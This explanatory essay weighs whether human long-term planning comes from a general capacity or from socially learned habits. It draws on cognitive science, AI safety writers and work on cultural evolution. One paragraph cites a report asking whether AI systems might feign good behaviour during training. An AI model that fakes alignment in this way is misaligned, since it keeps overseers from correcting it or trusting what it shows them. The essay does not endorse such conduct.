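# Is there a general-purpose core of agency in humans?

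## What the question asks

People work towards results that are months or years away. They apply for visas and train for professions, and when one route fails they often find another. Agency here means this ability to act in order to achieve a result. The question is whether this behaviour comes from a single capacity that people can use for almost any goal, or mostly from many separate habits and rules of thumb that they learned from others.

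Elias Schmied put the question in this form in *Social agency*, an essay he wrote in January 2023 and published in 2026. He argues that what looks like long-term planning in humans is a collection of distinct, socially learned behaviours, so the human case gives no reason to believe in a simple "core of agency". He calls the essay a braindump and says he knows little about the relevant fields. Some of the most useful distinctions come from readers' comments on the essay.

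### The terms

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent has a motive to bring about. An action is *goal-directed* in the technical sense when a person chooses it for the outcome they expect, so that the action changes when the outcome loses its value or no longer follows. Behaviour can serve a goal without being goal-directed in this sense.

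A *habit* lacks this sensitivity. The situation triggers the action because the action was rewarded there before, whatever its outcome is worth now. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe human habits as links in memory that let a context bring a response to mind directly. For example, someone who has moved the kitchen bin may still carry a teabag to the old corner out of habit.

*Planning* means choosing an action by working out in advance where the available actions lead and comparing the results. It needs a *world model*, a person's stored knowledge of what follows from what, which the person can use to predict outcomes they have never experienced. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide such a model into three parts. Transitions specify which situation an action leads to. Outcomes specify the important things in that situation, such as a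 particular food. Utilities specify how much an outcome is worth to the animal at the moment, which for food depends on hunger.

A world model used for planning also has to be causal, as Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) point out in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, because knowing a correlation is enough to predict an event but not to change it. Someone whose alarm clock rings every morning just before the newspaper arrives can use the alarm to predict the delivery, but can't get the paper sooner by setting the alarm earlier.

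Using a world model is harder than acquiring one. Ten junctions with two turnings each give 1,024 routes to compare, and Daw and colleagues regard a full comparison of many long sequences as practically impossible. They describe two ways to avoid it. Pruning means exploring only some of the routes, and caching means storing the expected value of a situation or action so that no search is necessary next time. A planner can combine them by looking a few steps ahead and using stored values for whatever lies beyond. The claim that humans have a general planning capacity therefore requires only that they can do some search through a model for new goals, not that they compute everything.

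A *heuristic* is a simple rule for acting or deciding that succeeds often enough without anyone working out the consequences. For example, a person can live by "Honesty is the best policy" without calculating each time whether honesty is to their advantage. Unlike a habit, a heuristic can apply to a situation the person has never faced, and one person can pass it to another in a sentence. It is therefore harder to distinguish a person who plans from one who lives by heuristics than from one who lives by habit alone.

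The term *social learning* confused some of Schmied's readers until a commenter pointed out that it covered two different things. One is learning through other people. You imitate those around you, and their approval or disapproval strengthens some of what you picked up and weakens the rest. The other is learning how to get social results, above all approval, by whatever means. In an example from Ho and colleagues that fits this second sense, Grace notices, or half notices, that Harold smiles whenever she uses a certain phrase, and she comes to use it more often around him. She has learned to get a smile without copying anyone. An apprentice who learns to cut a dovetail by watching a joiner has copied a method, but the result is a joint that holds rather than a social one.

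The commenter took Schmied's claim to be about the apprentice's kind of learning. In this debate, "social learning" is best kept for that kind, which is learning from what other people do, say or teach, whether or not the goal is social. Schmied's own account connects learning from others with social goals, since he thinks people often copy because they want others to see them as a certain sort of person. The opposite of social learning, which researchers call asocial learning, is learning alone, with no demonstration, instruction or approval from anyone.

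### An apple and a loaf of bread

A small example, based on the analysis by Daw and colleagues, distinguishes a planner from someone acting from habit and from someone copying others. A path forks, with an apple worth 10 on the left and bread worth 6 on the right, and everyone who knows the fork goes left. They then eat a large meal of apples, which reduces the value of one more apple to 2.

The planner consults a world model. Going left leads to an apple, now worth 2, and going right leads to bread, still worth 6, so she goes right on her next trip. Only one entry in her model has changed, and she did not first have to walk to the apple and find it less rewarding. If someone had swapped the two foods instead, she could have adjusted just by seeing the new arrangement.

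The creature of habit has no entry for apples at all. It has two stored numbers, 10 for going left and 6 for going right, which summarise how well each turning has paid in the past. After each trip it moves the stored value of the turning it took a fixed fraction of the way towards what the trip yielded:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (what the trip yielded − old value)

The 0.2 is the learning rate. The first trip after the meal yields 2 instead of the stored value of 10, so the value of left drops by 1.6 to 8.4. That is still above 6, so the creature goes left again. The second trip lowers the value to 7.12 and the third to about 6.10, still just above the bread's 6. The fourth takes it to about 5.28, and on the fifth trip the creature turns right. In general, the value after *n* trips is 2 + 8 × 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 6 at *n* = 4. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the four trips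 to two, but stored values would also change more after every unlucky trip.

When hunger returns and the apple is worth 10 again, the planner immediately goes back to turning left. The creature of habit still has 5.28 stored for left and 6 for right, so it keeps eating bread, and it won't learn that the apple's value has risen unless it occasionally turns left at random. Daw and colleagues also describe an older view in psychology, in which a habit is only an association between a stimulus and a response and contains no values. On either view, the apple's current value doesn't affect the habitual choice.

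The copier goes where other people go. If the others have eaten the same meal and switch to bread, the copier switches with them, possibly on the first trip. If they are still hungry and keep going left, the copier follows them to an apple he does not want. Following the majority is a heuristic, and a good one as long as the others know the fork and share his tastes.

These labels describe single choices more than kinds of people. Molinaro and Collins find that people judge the worth of whole goals from the same three sources: their own experience, a world model, or social cues. Someone may decide to become a doctor after thinking about the salary and the comforts it would buy, or after seeing others pursue medicine. A person can also combine copying and planning, either by planning how to reach a copied goal or by using copied steps in a plan.

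An observer who sees someone turn right after the meal cannot tell whether that person is planning or copying, and an observer who sees only the fifth trip cannot rule out habit either. Shohamy and Daw (2015), in *Integrating memories to guide decisions*, point out that the same lever press or turn in a maze can come from several systems that work quite differently inside. They add that even when a choice clearly combines separate pieces of knowledge, it does not show whether the brain combined them at the moment of decision or earlier.

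To tell the planner from the creature of habit, we therefore have to change the circumstances and look closely at the first choice afterwards. Laboratory tests of habit use this principle. Telling the planner from the copier requires removing the people he could copy or arranging for them to be wrong. Habits often begin as plans, as Ho and colleagues note, and become automatic with repetition, so someone who acts from habit today may once have thought the matter through.

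### Three things "core" can mean

A core of agency is, loosely, a capacity or small set of procedures that a person can use to pursue almost any goal. People who argue about whether humans have one do not always mean the same thing by it.

Some people take the core to be a planning procedure that is present from birth as part of the brain's basic design, much as a chess program has the search procedure its programmers wrote. People would learn their world model from experience, but they wouldn't have to learn how to plan with it. One commenter on Schmied's essay had independently come to doubt this. He observed that engineers know how to program a search through possible futures, but said this doesn't mean brains have a built-in counterpart.

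Others mean a general procedure that each person works out from experience. Schmied presents this as the common view, and it is the main view he argues against. On this view, a newborn who does not plan becomes an adult who does, as reflexes generalise to heuristics and heuristics to a planning algorithm. Another commenter sketched how this might happen. When a short-term plan that a person has reasoned about goes better than expected, the person reasons more often and about matters further in the future.

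On the most modest reading, the core is a small set of general-purpose behaviours. A commenter who accepted much of the essay still thought that humans have a core in this sense, only "smaller and simpler than we might naively think". Checking one's own reasoning could be one of these behaviours, since it helps with a tax return as much as with a travel plan. The same commenter acknowledged that children may learn even this from a schoolteacher who tells them to check their work for mistakes.

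That concession separates how widely a person can use a procedure from where the procedure came from. A kit that children pick up at school would be both general-purpose and socially learned. Schmied would be right about its origin, and a defender of the core would be right that it serves almost any goal. A single skill can also have more than one origin. In another commenter's example, a chess player gets the idea of looking several moves ahead from other people, then finds out by playing which ways of looking ahead win games.

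The readings also require different evidence, so a result can support one without affecting the other two. A mechanism present from birth should appear early and in every society, however differently adults teach their children. If people work out a general procedure for themselves, it should appear in people who had no one to copy, and it should improve with practice. A kit should help a person with tasks that have little in common.

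### Degrees of goal-directedness

Goal-directed behaviour comes in degrees, and the usual example of the low end is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the threshold of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word to ask whether humans might be sphexish too, but less obviously.

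Real wasps are more flexible than the one in the story. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp and reported that the others he tried in that colony were just as obstinate. But in another colony, Fabre saw wasps of the same species seize the cricket after two or three rounds and drag it straight in. The anecdote can still illustrate the end of the scale, but it doesn't describe wasps in general. It also shows why we shouldn't judge a whole animal, or a person, by one rigid episode.

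Joe Carlsmith uses the scale in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training. The sphexish end is for systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal breaks down when circumstances change a little, and the other end is for systems that adjust and keep promoting the goal. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. A person given an arbitrary task they have never done can reason about how to do it and will often manage decently at the first attempt. Yet the same person may reach into a cookie jar while walking past, without having decided to. Heuristics can also work better than reasoning. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the rules might fail in another market.

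Carlsmith also distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent's goal is separate from the engine that pursues it, so the goal can be replaced without changing the engine. A messy agent is driven by a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which part is the goal and which is the ability to pursue it. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit men applying for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the tasks. If Bob had a clean engine, he should do the job as well as Fred. Carlsmith expects him to do it worse because horror and pity would get in his way. He grants that plenty of people perform well for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies inside governments they despise. If humans do have a core of agency, it may therefore be easier to direct at some goals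 than at others.

### Agency and general intelligence

Schmied regards this question as largely independent of the familiar dispute over whether human intelligence is general or a bundle of specialised tricks. By intelligence he means the capacity to learn to do tasks competently, and he thinks it likely that this capacity is general. His disagreement is over how it becomes long-term planning.

He imagines an animal as clever as a human, with equally good learning algorithms but less innate desire for social reward. He guesses that it would become very good at moving through its surroundings and meeting its bodily needs, but would never develop what people call general planning. The guess may be wrong, but it illustrates why the breadth of human learning doesn't settle whether humans have a general-purpose core of agency. A brain that can learn chess, welding and Portuguese could just as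 well rely on routines copied from other people.

Schmied's claim is also narrower than its slogans suggest. He accepts that people have very general heuristics for dealing with their immediate physical and social environment; his objection concerns planning over long periods. A walker who switches from apples to bread after a heavy meal doesn't contradict his claim, because the food is only one turn away. The dispute is about cases like the aspiring doctor's, where the result is years away and other people have already laid out most of the steps towards it.

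## The case for a general planning capacity

Defenders of a general planning capacity can point to means-ends analysis, a procedure simple enough to run on a computer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived at it in 1957 while writing programs meant to solve problems the way people do, and it was central to their theory of human problem solving for ten years.

### Means-ends analysis

In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) describes the procedure as a cycle. A person compares the present situation with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If she can take the action, she takes it and compares again. If something prevents it, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the cycle starts again.

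Newell and Simon's own example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school and whose car won't start.

| Goal | Difference | What would reduce it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son at nursery school | Distance | Driving there | The car doesn't work |
| A working car | No good battery | A new battery from the repair shop | The shop doesn't know he needs one |
| A shop that knows | No communication | A telephone call | None |

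The father can make the call at once, and he then completes the goals from the bottom of the table up. He calls the shop, the shop fits the battery, and he drives his son to school.

Nothing in the cycle concerns schools or cars. The father has to know that driving reduces distance and that cars need batteries, but he could use the same facts to fetch a sofa or visit his mother. A father without a car would go through the same cycle using what he knew about buses. A person with a new goal may need new facts but not a new way of planning.

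This separation of facts from procedure also fills a gap in an older theory. The psychologist Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze learns where the paths lead and that its goal turns this knowledge into movement. His critic Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman had left the rat buried in thought, without explaining how it came to move. Anderson answers that a problem-solving method such as means-ends analysis converts knowledge into action.

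People seem to build these chains of goals in their heads. In a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Anderson quotes a player who wanted disc 4 on the third peg. Disc 3 was in the way, so the player decided to move it to the second peg. Disc 1 was in the way of that move, so the player moved disc 1 first. Anderson and a colleague found that people take longer over a move when they have to set up more subgoals before it. If players only invented their reasons afterwards, the number of subgoals should not affect how long they take.

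A puzzle takes minutes, but Schmied's claim is about plans that take months or years. A commenter on Schmied's essay described a longer case. The commenter wanted to live in the UK, chose a visa, worked out when it had to arrive to fit with other travel, and concluded that a supervisor would have to agree to a particular graduation date. The commenter also estimated the chance of success from earlier applicants' reports and wrote the application for officials who mark against a fixed list of criteria. Schmied replied that a person becomes this sophisticated by taking in many such facts and ideas, from wanting to be diligent or impressively clever. That may explain where the commenter got the facts and ideas, but it doesn't explain how the commenter combined them into a plan that fit a set of dates nobody else had.

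Most of daily life doesn't feel like planning, but Anderson reports that Newell argued routine and effortful activity differ only in the amount of search. Someone adding up a restaurant bill knows the next step without searching for it, and moves smoothly into searching when something unexpected turns up. On this view, the capacity to plan is always available, but experience makes it unnecessary most of the time.

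### How much of problem solving is general

Newell and Simon became more cautious about their procedure, means-ends analysis. *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as it stood in 1970, treats it as a special case of a broader process in which people search selectively, using whatever clues a problem offers about where to look. In one of their puzzles, people replace the letters in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with digits so that the sum is correct, knowing only that D is 5. The nine remaining digits allow 362,880 assignments. Anyone trying five a minute without rest would need about 25 days on average, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They begin with the columns that leave the least choice, such as the last one, where 5 + 5 means that T is 0 and a 1 carries over.

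People solving cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which each letter in a sum stands for a digit, work out the letters in roughly the same order. Simon and Newell attribute most of this similarity to the puzzle, because anyone who works through the most constrained columns first will find the letters in that order. The shared order is therefore weak evidence of shared planning machinery. The better people adapt to a task, the less their behaviour reveals about the mechanism behind it, so a general planner would look the same as someone who had only learned a good trick for such sums.

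Little stayed constant across tasks except that people work on one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory. Chess players, for example, follow one line of play until they reach a position they can judge, then go back to the start and try another. Simon and Newell show that a different way of organising the search would be more efficient but would require players to remember too many positions. Every player in the research they cite searched one line at a time, so what players have in common may be a limit on memory more than a method of planning.

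Simon and Newell also concede that they had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks (chess, logic proofs and letter puzzles), and that it covers only what happens after a person has found a way to represent the problem. Finding the representation can be most of the work of solving it. For example, a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players needs 108 matches, because each match eliminates one player and only the winner is left. Someone who tried to find the number by drawing up schedules would face hopelessly many of them. Simon and Newell had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" to how people arrive at such representations. If people mostly get them from teachers and colleagues, a general search procedure explains less of their success than it first appears to.

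Anderson's evidence on expertise also limits the claim. He cites an estimate that people need about ten years to reach a master's level in most professions, and he concludes that experts owe their skill to learning their field, not to superior problem-solving ability. His own group estimated that a modest one-semester course in the programming language LISP teaches around 500 separate rules. The group found no evidence that students learn similar rules at similar rates, and Anderson infers that they learn each rule independently. He still believes that means-ends analysis is innate in humans and other primates, but the support he mentions is only suggestive. Chimpanzees use tools, and the psychologist David Klahr argued that children can do means-ends analysis once they understand a problem well enough. Anderson's theory therefore has a small fixed procedure that works on a very large body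 of learned rules.

### Plans that last

Means-ends analysis explains how someone finds a plan. Since the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman has studied what plans do once people have them. Suppose you decide on Monday to visit a friend on Saturday. You stop weighing other uses of Saturday, turn down an invitation that clashes, and later work out which train to take. Your friend can buy food for two. The plan was incomplete when you made it, and it was useful partly because you didn't reconsider it every morning.

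Bratman argues that planning is a core capacity that lets people organise their actions over long periods, act together on shared intentions, and maintain institutions with rules, all of which other animals do little or not at all. His account also suggests how people with limited time to think could pursue goals that are years away. An aspiring doctor doesn't have to compare careers again before each exam, because she has already chosen medicine and only has to work out how to pass.

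Bratman's argument about what planning contributes to human life supports the claim that one capacity serves a great many goals. It doesn't establish where that capacity comes from, because everything he describes could be true even if each child learned from its parents to make plans and keep them.

### Steven Byrnes's account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism by which the brain could plan. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which summarises a series of his essays, describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner does more of what has brought reward and less of what has brought pain, and a model-based one also uses a world model to predict what will happen. Byrnes holds that the rewards are innate, such as eating when hungry, and that every human desire, including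 desires for compassion and justice, derives from them directly or indirectly.

In his account, a decision begins when the cortex produces a thought, drawing on a world model it has built from experience. The thought may be a memory, an intention to stand up or a plan for next year. Other circuits, perhaps thousands, each predict one consequence of that thought for the body, such as a sweet taste or tears. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring is mostly innate, combine these predictions with the body's present state, including hunger and pain, and rate the thought as good or bad. A thought rated good persists, begins to control the muscles and brings up further thoughts. If the thought is rated bad, the cortex drops it and produces another. For example, someone might think of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and act on whichever thought gets the better rating.

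Byrnes gives an example of a plan involving prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He imagines that he ate a slice two years ago and loved it, so his brain learned to expect something good from the thought of eating another. Now he thinks of ordering one a week ahead. With made-up scores, the thought of phoning a bakery might get −1 because it's a chore, and the cortex would drop that thought if it came alone. But if eating the cake gets +4, the combined thought of phoning the bakery and eating the cake next week gets +3, and it lasts long enough for him to pick up the phone.

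The week's delay is less of a problem here than it would be for a creature that acts only from habit, which can't learn that phoning was worthwhile until the cake arrives. In Byrnes's account, the person only has to learn from reward that the cake is good, and they learned that immediately, from the first bite. The knowledge that orders lead to deliveries is part of their world model. Schmied thinks the explanation fails here, and he redescribes the plan as a socially learned association between wanting food and ordering it.

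Byrnes allows for social learning, but he thinks people copy others because they want to. If you want an apple and see someone take one from a cupboard, you go to the same cupboard because you have learned where to find something you already wanted. If the most admired children at school take up skateboarding, you may start to want a skateboard, because innate social drives have given you a new desire. In both cases, the same process of producing and rating thoughts leads to the action, so proof that someone got an idea from other people does not refute Byrnes.

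Byrnes presents this account as his own proposal, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises it as a remarkable synthesis, but the essay's author already held a similar view, having suggested in 2016 that evolved signals train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes also offers a reason to expect a single procedure. Some tasks have one best algorithm. For example, engineers who need to break a signal into its frequencies use the fast Fourier transform, which people have invented independently several times. Perhaps there is likewise one best way to figure things out and get things done, and evolution found it. Byrnes says this isn't a strong argument.

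### Planning that grows out of heuristics

Byrnes thinks the machinery for rating thoughts is inborn, but other writers think a general planner can develop from much simpler material. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, a baby who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view. As the child's world model grows, the same tendency starts to favour plans that lead to juice in another room. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard and think a person's values consist of many shards. *Social agency* counts the theory's supporters among those who believe general planning develops from planning single movements.

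Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, describes such a development in more detail, using an artificial player of a platform game. At first, the player has only fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. Then its jump height starts to vary from level to level, so it learns to test the jump and adjust its reactions. Next, abilities begin to combine. In some levels, the jump button also fires a shot, which is useful near enemies and harmful near fragile vases. Ten abilities can combine in 1,013 ways, too many to learn one at a time, so the player has to work out new reactions for itself. To do that, it needs some measure of whether a change helps, which amounts to a goal.

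Trying out new reactions in the game can be fatal, so a player does better by first trying them in imagination, which requires a world model. Once the model includes the player's actual surroundings, the player can plan by searching it for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ruthenis expects planning to take over gradually from the older reactions, because it works in unfamiliar situations where they fail. Planning also leads the player into more of these situations, where it becomes even more useful.

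Ruthenis says the details of this story are almost certainly wrong, and it isn't based on any experiment on humans. Still, it shows that a general planner needn't appear all at once. It also brings Ruthenis closer to Schmied's view, since Ruthenis describes agency as little more than a collection of heuristics for producing better heuristics. The two differ over what drives the process. Ruthenis's player has to plan because it keeps meeting combinations it has no ready response for. A human in the same position can often ask someone or watch what others do, and may never need to take the later steps. In Ruthenis's story, the change could also happen over many generations of evolution, in which case children would inherit the planner rather than develop it.

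### From the savannah to the moon

The best-known argument for a general capacity is that humans can do things their brains did not evolve to do. Schmied associates it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who describes humans as having generalised from the savannah to the moon. Natural selection shaped human brains through tasks such as making stone tools, finding food and outwitting rivals. It never favoured skill at orbital mechanics, yet humans landed on the moon, so whatever it produced must work far outside those tasks. Byrnes makes the same point by contrasting birds' specific evolved capacity to build nests with humans' lack of one for going to the moon.

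Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that long projects run into problems nobody foresaw, so someone who reliably completes them has to keep finding new ways back towards the goal. A fixed list of routines would eventually fail to cover the problems that arise.

The psychologist Steven Pinker explains why selection might have favoured such flexibility. He argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations, but humans can defeat these defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, for example by setting a trap, cooking a poisonous root or driving a herd towards a cliff. Pinker thinks minds adapted to foraging could do science because people later extended their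 concepts of objects and forces to abstract subjects by analogy. He also includes language and cooperation in the niche, because a good trick is more useful when people can share it.

The obvious objection is that people needed more than the minds that evolved on the savannah to reach the moon. Some 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they inherited Newton's mechanics, centuries of metalworking and decades of experiments with rockets. People with much the same brains had lived for tens of thousands of years without achieving anything close to a moon landing. If the planning capacity hardly changed while the achievements changed enormously, accumulated culture must account for most of the difference.

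Defenders reply that culture can only accumulate what somebody has added, and that each addition had to be new to someone. But new things can also arise by accident, which weakens this reply. A potter who misjudges the clay may get a stronger pot, and if the neighbours copy it, technique improves without anyone having planned it. Defenders therefore need cases that luck and copying cannot explain.

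In 1962, NASA had to choose how Apollo would land on the moon. It could send one large spacecraft down to the surface and back, or leave the main ship in orbit around the moon and send down a small lander. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for the lander, which saved a great deal of weight because the fuel and heat shield for the journey home could stay in orbit. Yuri Kondratyuk had worked out the same idea on paper decades earlier. Neither man had an earlier moon landing to copy, and NASA couldn't send crews to test each method. People compared the methods in advance by calculating where each would lead, which is planning in the strict sense.

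Cases like this show that human achievement involves more than copied routines and lucky variations. They don't show that the ability is inborn, since Houbolt and Kondratyuk calculated with mathematics that other people had taught them, and they may also have learned from others how to compare designs. Nor do they show that most people plan this way. A few inventors in each generation would be enough to produce the history Yudkowsky points to, even if everyone else lived almost entirely by copying them.

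## The case for socially learned habits

Schmied tries to explain how people who mostly copy one another could end up looking like planners. He presents the argument loosely in his essay, but it has four steps.

1. Rewards for long plans come too late to teach them. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead does thousands of other things before eating it, and the taste gives no clue as to which of them produced the cake. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. Schmied's guess is that the brain doesn't solve it over long delays.
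2. Approval comes at once, and it can reward almost any behaviour. Food only rewards what leads to food, but adults can praise a child for praying, saving money or revising for a distant exam. People can also supply the approval themselves, by feeling that they are acting like the sort of person they want to be.
3. Cultures keep the patterns that happened to succeed. Successful people gain status and others imitate them, so over perhaps tens of thousands of years, routines that served some goal spread further than routines that didn't.
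4. People therefore grow up among routines that already look goal-directed, and they act them out.

Schmied's example of the last step is a student near the end of school who starts looking at colleges. The student does this because it's normal, because nothing else comes to mind, or because the kind of person they want to be would do it. A more sophisticated case is the Silicon Valley founder. Founders who succeed gain status, and people who take on the role have to describe themselves as pursuing a goal. They also pick up smaller habits that help, such as asking for advice and pushing people.

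The first step is a good argument against learning long plans by reward alone, but the planner in Byrnes's account predicts the delivery from her world model. Schmied asks where she got that knowledge, and the obvious answer is that somebody told her. This means other people helped build much of her world model, but it doesn't show that she can't search it. To show that, Schmied also needs the claim that modelling the wider world and planning through it takes more computation than a brain can manage. A commenter on Schmied's essay replied that everyone already knew perfect planning was infeasible. The open question is how well an approximation that takes little computation can do.

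Another commenter questioned whether approval is the only thing that can bridge the delay. Someone carrying out a plan keeps thinking about it along the way, so the plan is still in mind when the reward arrives. Schmied answered that this doesn't explain the hard part, which is how the plan came to exist. But the person could have borrowed the plan, as Schmied himself believes people do. People could then still learn from results which borrowed plans to keep, even if the results come months later.

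The third step can work with very little thought, because people often imitate whoever is successful or prestigious without asking why that person acts as they do. Researchers who study cultural evolution usually give individual thinking a larger role. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes sophisticated traditions as the product of many people in every generation applying "relatively weak individual intelligence" to inventing and selecting ideas. Even paper clips and dinner forks developed through a series of worse designs. Some customs, such as the long processing that makes bitter manioc safe to eat, may last only if people don't trust their own judgement about them. Schmied's fourth step follows most easily if most of culture is like manioc processing, rather than like paper clips, which people judged and improved as they copied them.

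### What Schmied concedes

Schmied says that some people obviously do some backchaining, which means working back from a desired result to what has to happen first. He also accepts that someone can imagine how their dream job would feel, become motivated by it and work back to a long-term plan, filling in the rest from stories they have absorbed. He thinks it would be absurd to deny that people build some version of general planning this way. He also allows that experience can weaken the influence of these stories. As people get older, they often care less about the ideals that drove them when they were young and more about comfort, sex and power.

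After these concessions, the dispute is mostly about whether social stories or general planning comes first. Schmied thinks people build something like general planning out of social stories. On the view he opposes, people start with general planning and social stories distort it.

He conceded even more in a reply to a commenter. The commenter thought that people have a built-in ability to change their picture of the world to fit an imagined situation and see what would follow. Schmied agreed that people do this, but said that they use a model made of stories, learned mainly through social feedback, rather than a model of the physical world. But someone who asks what would happen if they applied for a different visa, and then chooses based on the answer, is planning, however they learned the model they use.

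### Accumulated culture

The third step is much better supported than the rest of the essay. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human achievements come more from sharing information across networks and generations than from the power of individual brains. They criticise the "myth of the heroic brain", citing, for example, Pinker's description of an inventor who "racks his brain". Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one inventor, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia, but after seeing a cart, they could use the same idea in mills and clocks.

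Henrich and Muthukrishna describe an experiment in which people learned to reproduce a complicated image with photo-editing software, with each generation learning from the one before. Participants in some groups had more teachers than those in others. By the last generation, the worst performer in the groups with more teachers was better than the best performer in the others. This is strong evidence that what people can do depends on whom they can learn from, but weaker evidence that they copy without judgement, because the participants with more teachers picked out the best performers and combined techniques from several of them.

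Henrich and Muthukrishna also claim that culture changes how people think. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while schoolchildren who know fractions can solve problems that the cleverest people in those societies could not have solved. They think schools can also pass on skills such as self-control and willingness to wait for a reward. This claim is close to Schmied's view, since almost any long project requires patience.

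Arithmetic also shows that people can learn a skill entirely from others and still use it as a general procedure. A child who has learned long division can divide numbers she has never seen anyone divide. Planning could be a skill of this kind.

### Steps people do not take

If people had a general planner, they should use it on the goals they say matter most to them. Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, observes how often they don't. People spend years training for a career "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type all day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor. She lists useful steps that people don't take automatically:

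- asking what they are trying to achieve
- asking how they would know they had achieved it, and tracking their progress
- becoming curious about information that would help
- gathering that information, for example by finding out how others reached the same goal
- testing many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and noting which work
- putting most of their remaining effort into the best methods
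- checking that they really want the goal, and settling doubts about it in advance
- using their surroundings and company to stay motivated

Instead, Salamon writes, people act from habit or impulse, or they remember the goal and do something that feels connected with it. She compares this to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test, who fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, not because he secretly fears success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

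She adds that reasoning in words has little effect on motivation. She can understand that the glass floor of a tall building is safe, but this doesn't automatically change what she feels drawn to do. She could train herself by walking across it many times, but people don't automatically train themselves this way either.

Salamon and Schmied describe much the same behaviour, but Salamon's list of steps also counts against Schmied's view. The steps would help a comedian as much as an accountant, so anyone who learned them would have a general procedure. Salamon guesses that perhaps 5% of people reason well enough in the abstract to see the value of the steps when someone points them out, but she gives no source for the figure. Trials that teach people such steps give better evidence of how many can use them.

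In a May 2026 follow-up, Chris Lakin suggests that people who seem to pursue a goal badly may be pursuing a different one. Someone who says they want to get fit, but only does fun, sociable exercise, may be getting what they want. This makes human irrationality hard to use as evidence for either side, because an observer can nearly always find some goal that a person's behaviour serves well.

Schmied's argument relies heavily on human irrationality. He points out that people are inflexible and attached to the status quo, that they mostly change their minds when something socially important happens, and that most drug addicts don't make long-term plans to get drugs. He compares explaining this behavior as planning plus biases to adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their theory of planetary orbits fit their observations.

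But a planner with little time and poor information would make many of the same mistakes. The two explanations differ in which tasks people should find hard. A limited planner should do worse on tasks with more steps. A copier should manage complicated tasks that the neighbours do routinely, such as getting a mortgage, and neglect simple ones that nobody nearby does. Comparing salaries takes an afternoon, so Salamon's example fits the copier better. Still, she chose her examples to illustrate her point and doesn't estimate how many people make such comparisons.

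### What people can report about their own minds

Schmied came to his view through introspection. For about two months in 2022 he tried hard to understand his own desires and found only simple patterns triggered by his immediate thoughts. He didn't feel himself planning ahead.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the classic reason to distrust such reports. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people name a plausible cause, and they are right only when it happens to be the real one. In one experiment they review, people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice about whether to do so, and their opinions then moved towards the essays. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion,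 without noticing that it had changed.

*Stranger than Fiction* recounts Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, a consumer survey that asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite this study misidentify what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper might know that one pair seemed smoother without knowing that its position made it seem so.

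Nisbett and Wilson themselves made a similar distinction. In a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, they grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. A person can therefore report a plan accurately but be wrong about how they came up with it.

This weakens Schmied's evidence, because he reports the absence of a process. People don't feel themselves using converging lines to judge distance either, but their brains do it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* adds that people can infer what is happening in their minds from everyday theories, without access to it. Someone who suspects that planning is a social performance may start to see performance everywhere. The same doubt applies to people who report that they do plan, although their plans often leave other evidence,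 such as a request to graduate on a particular day.

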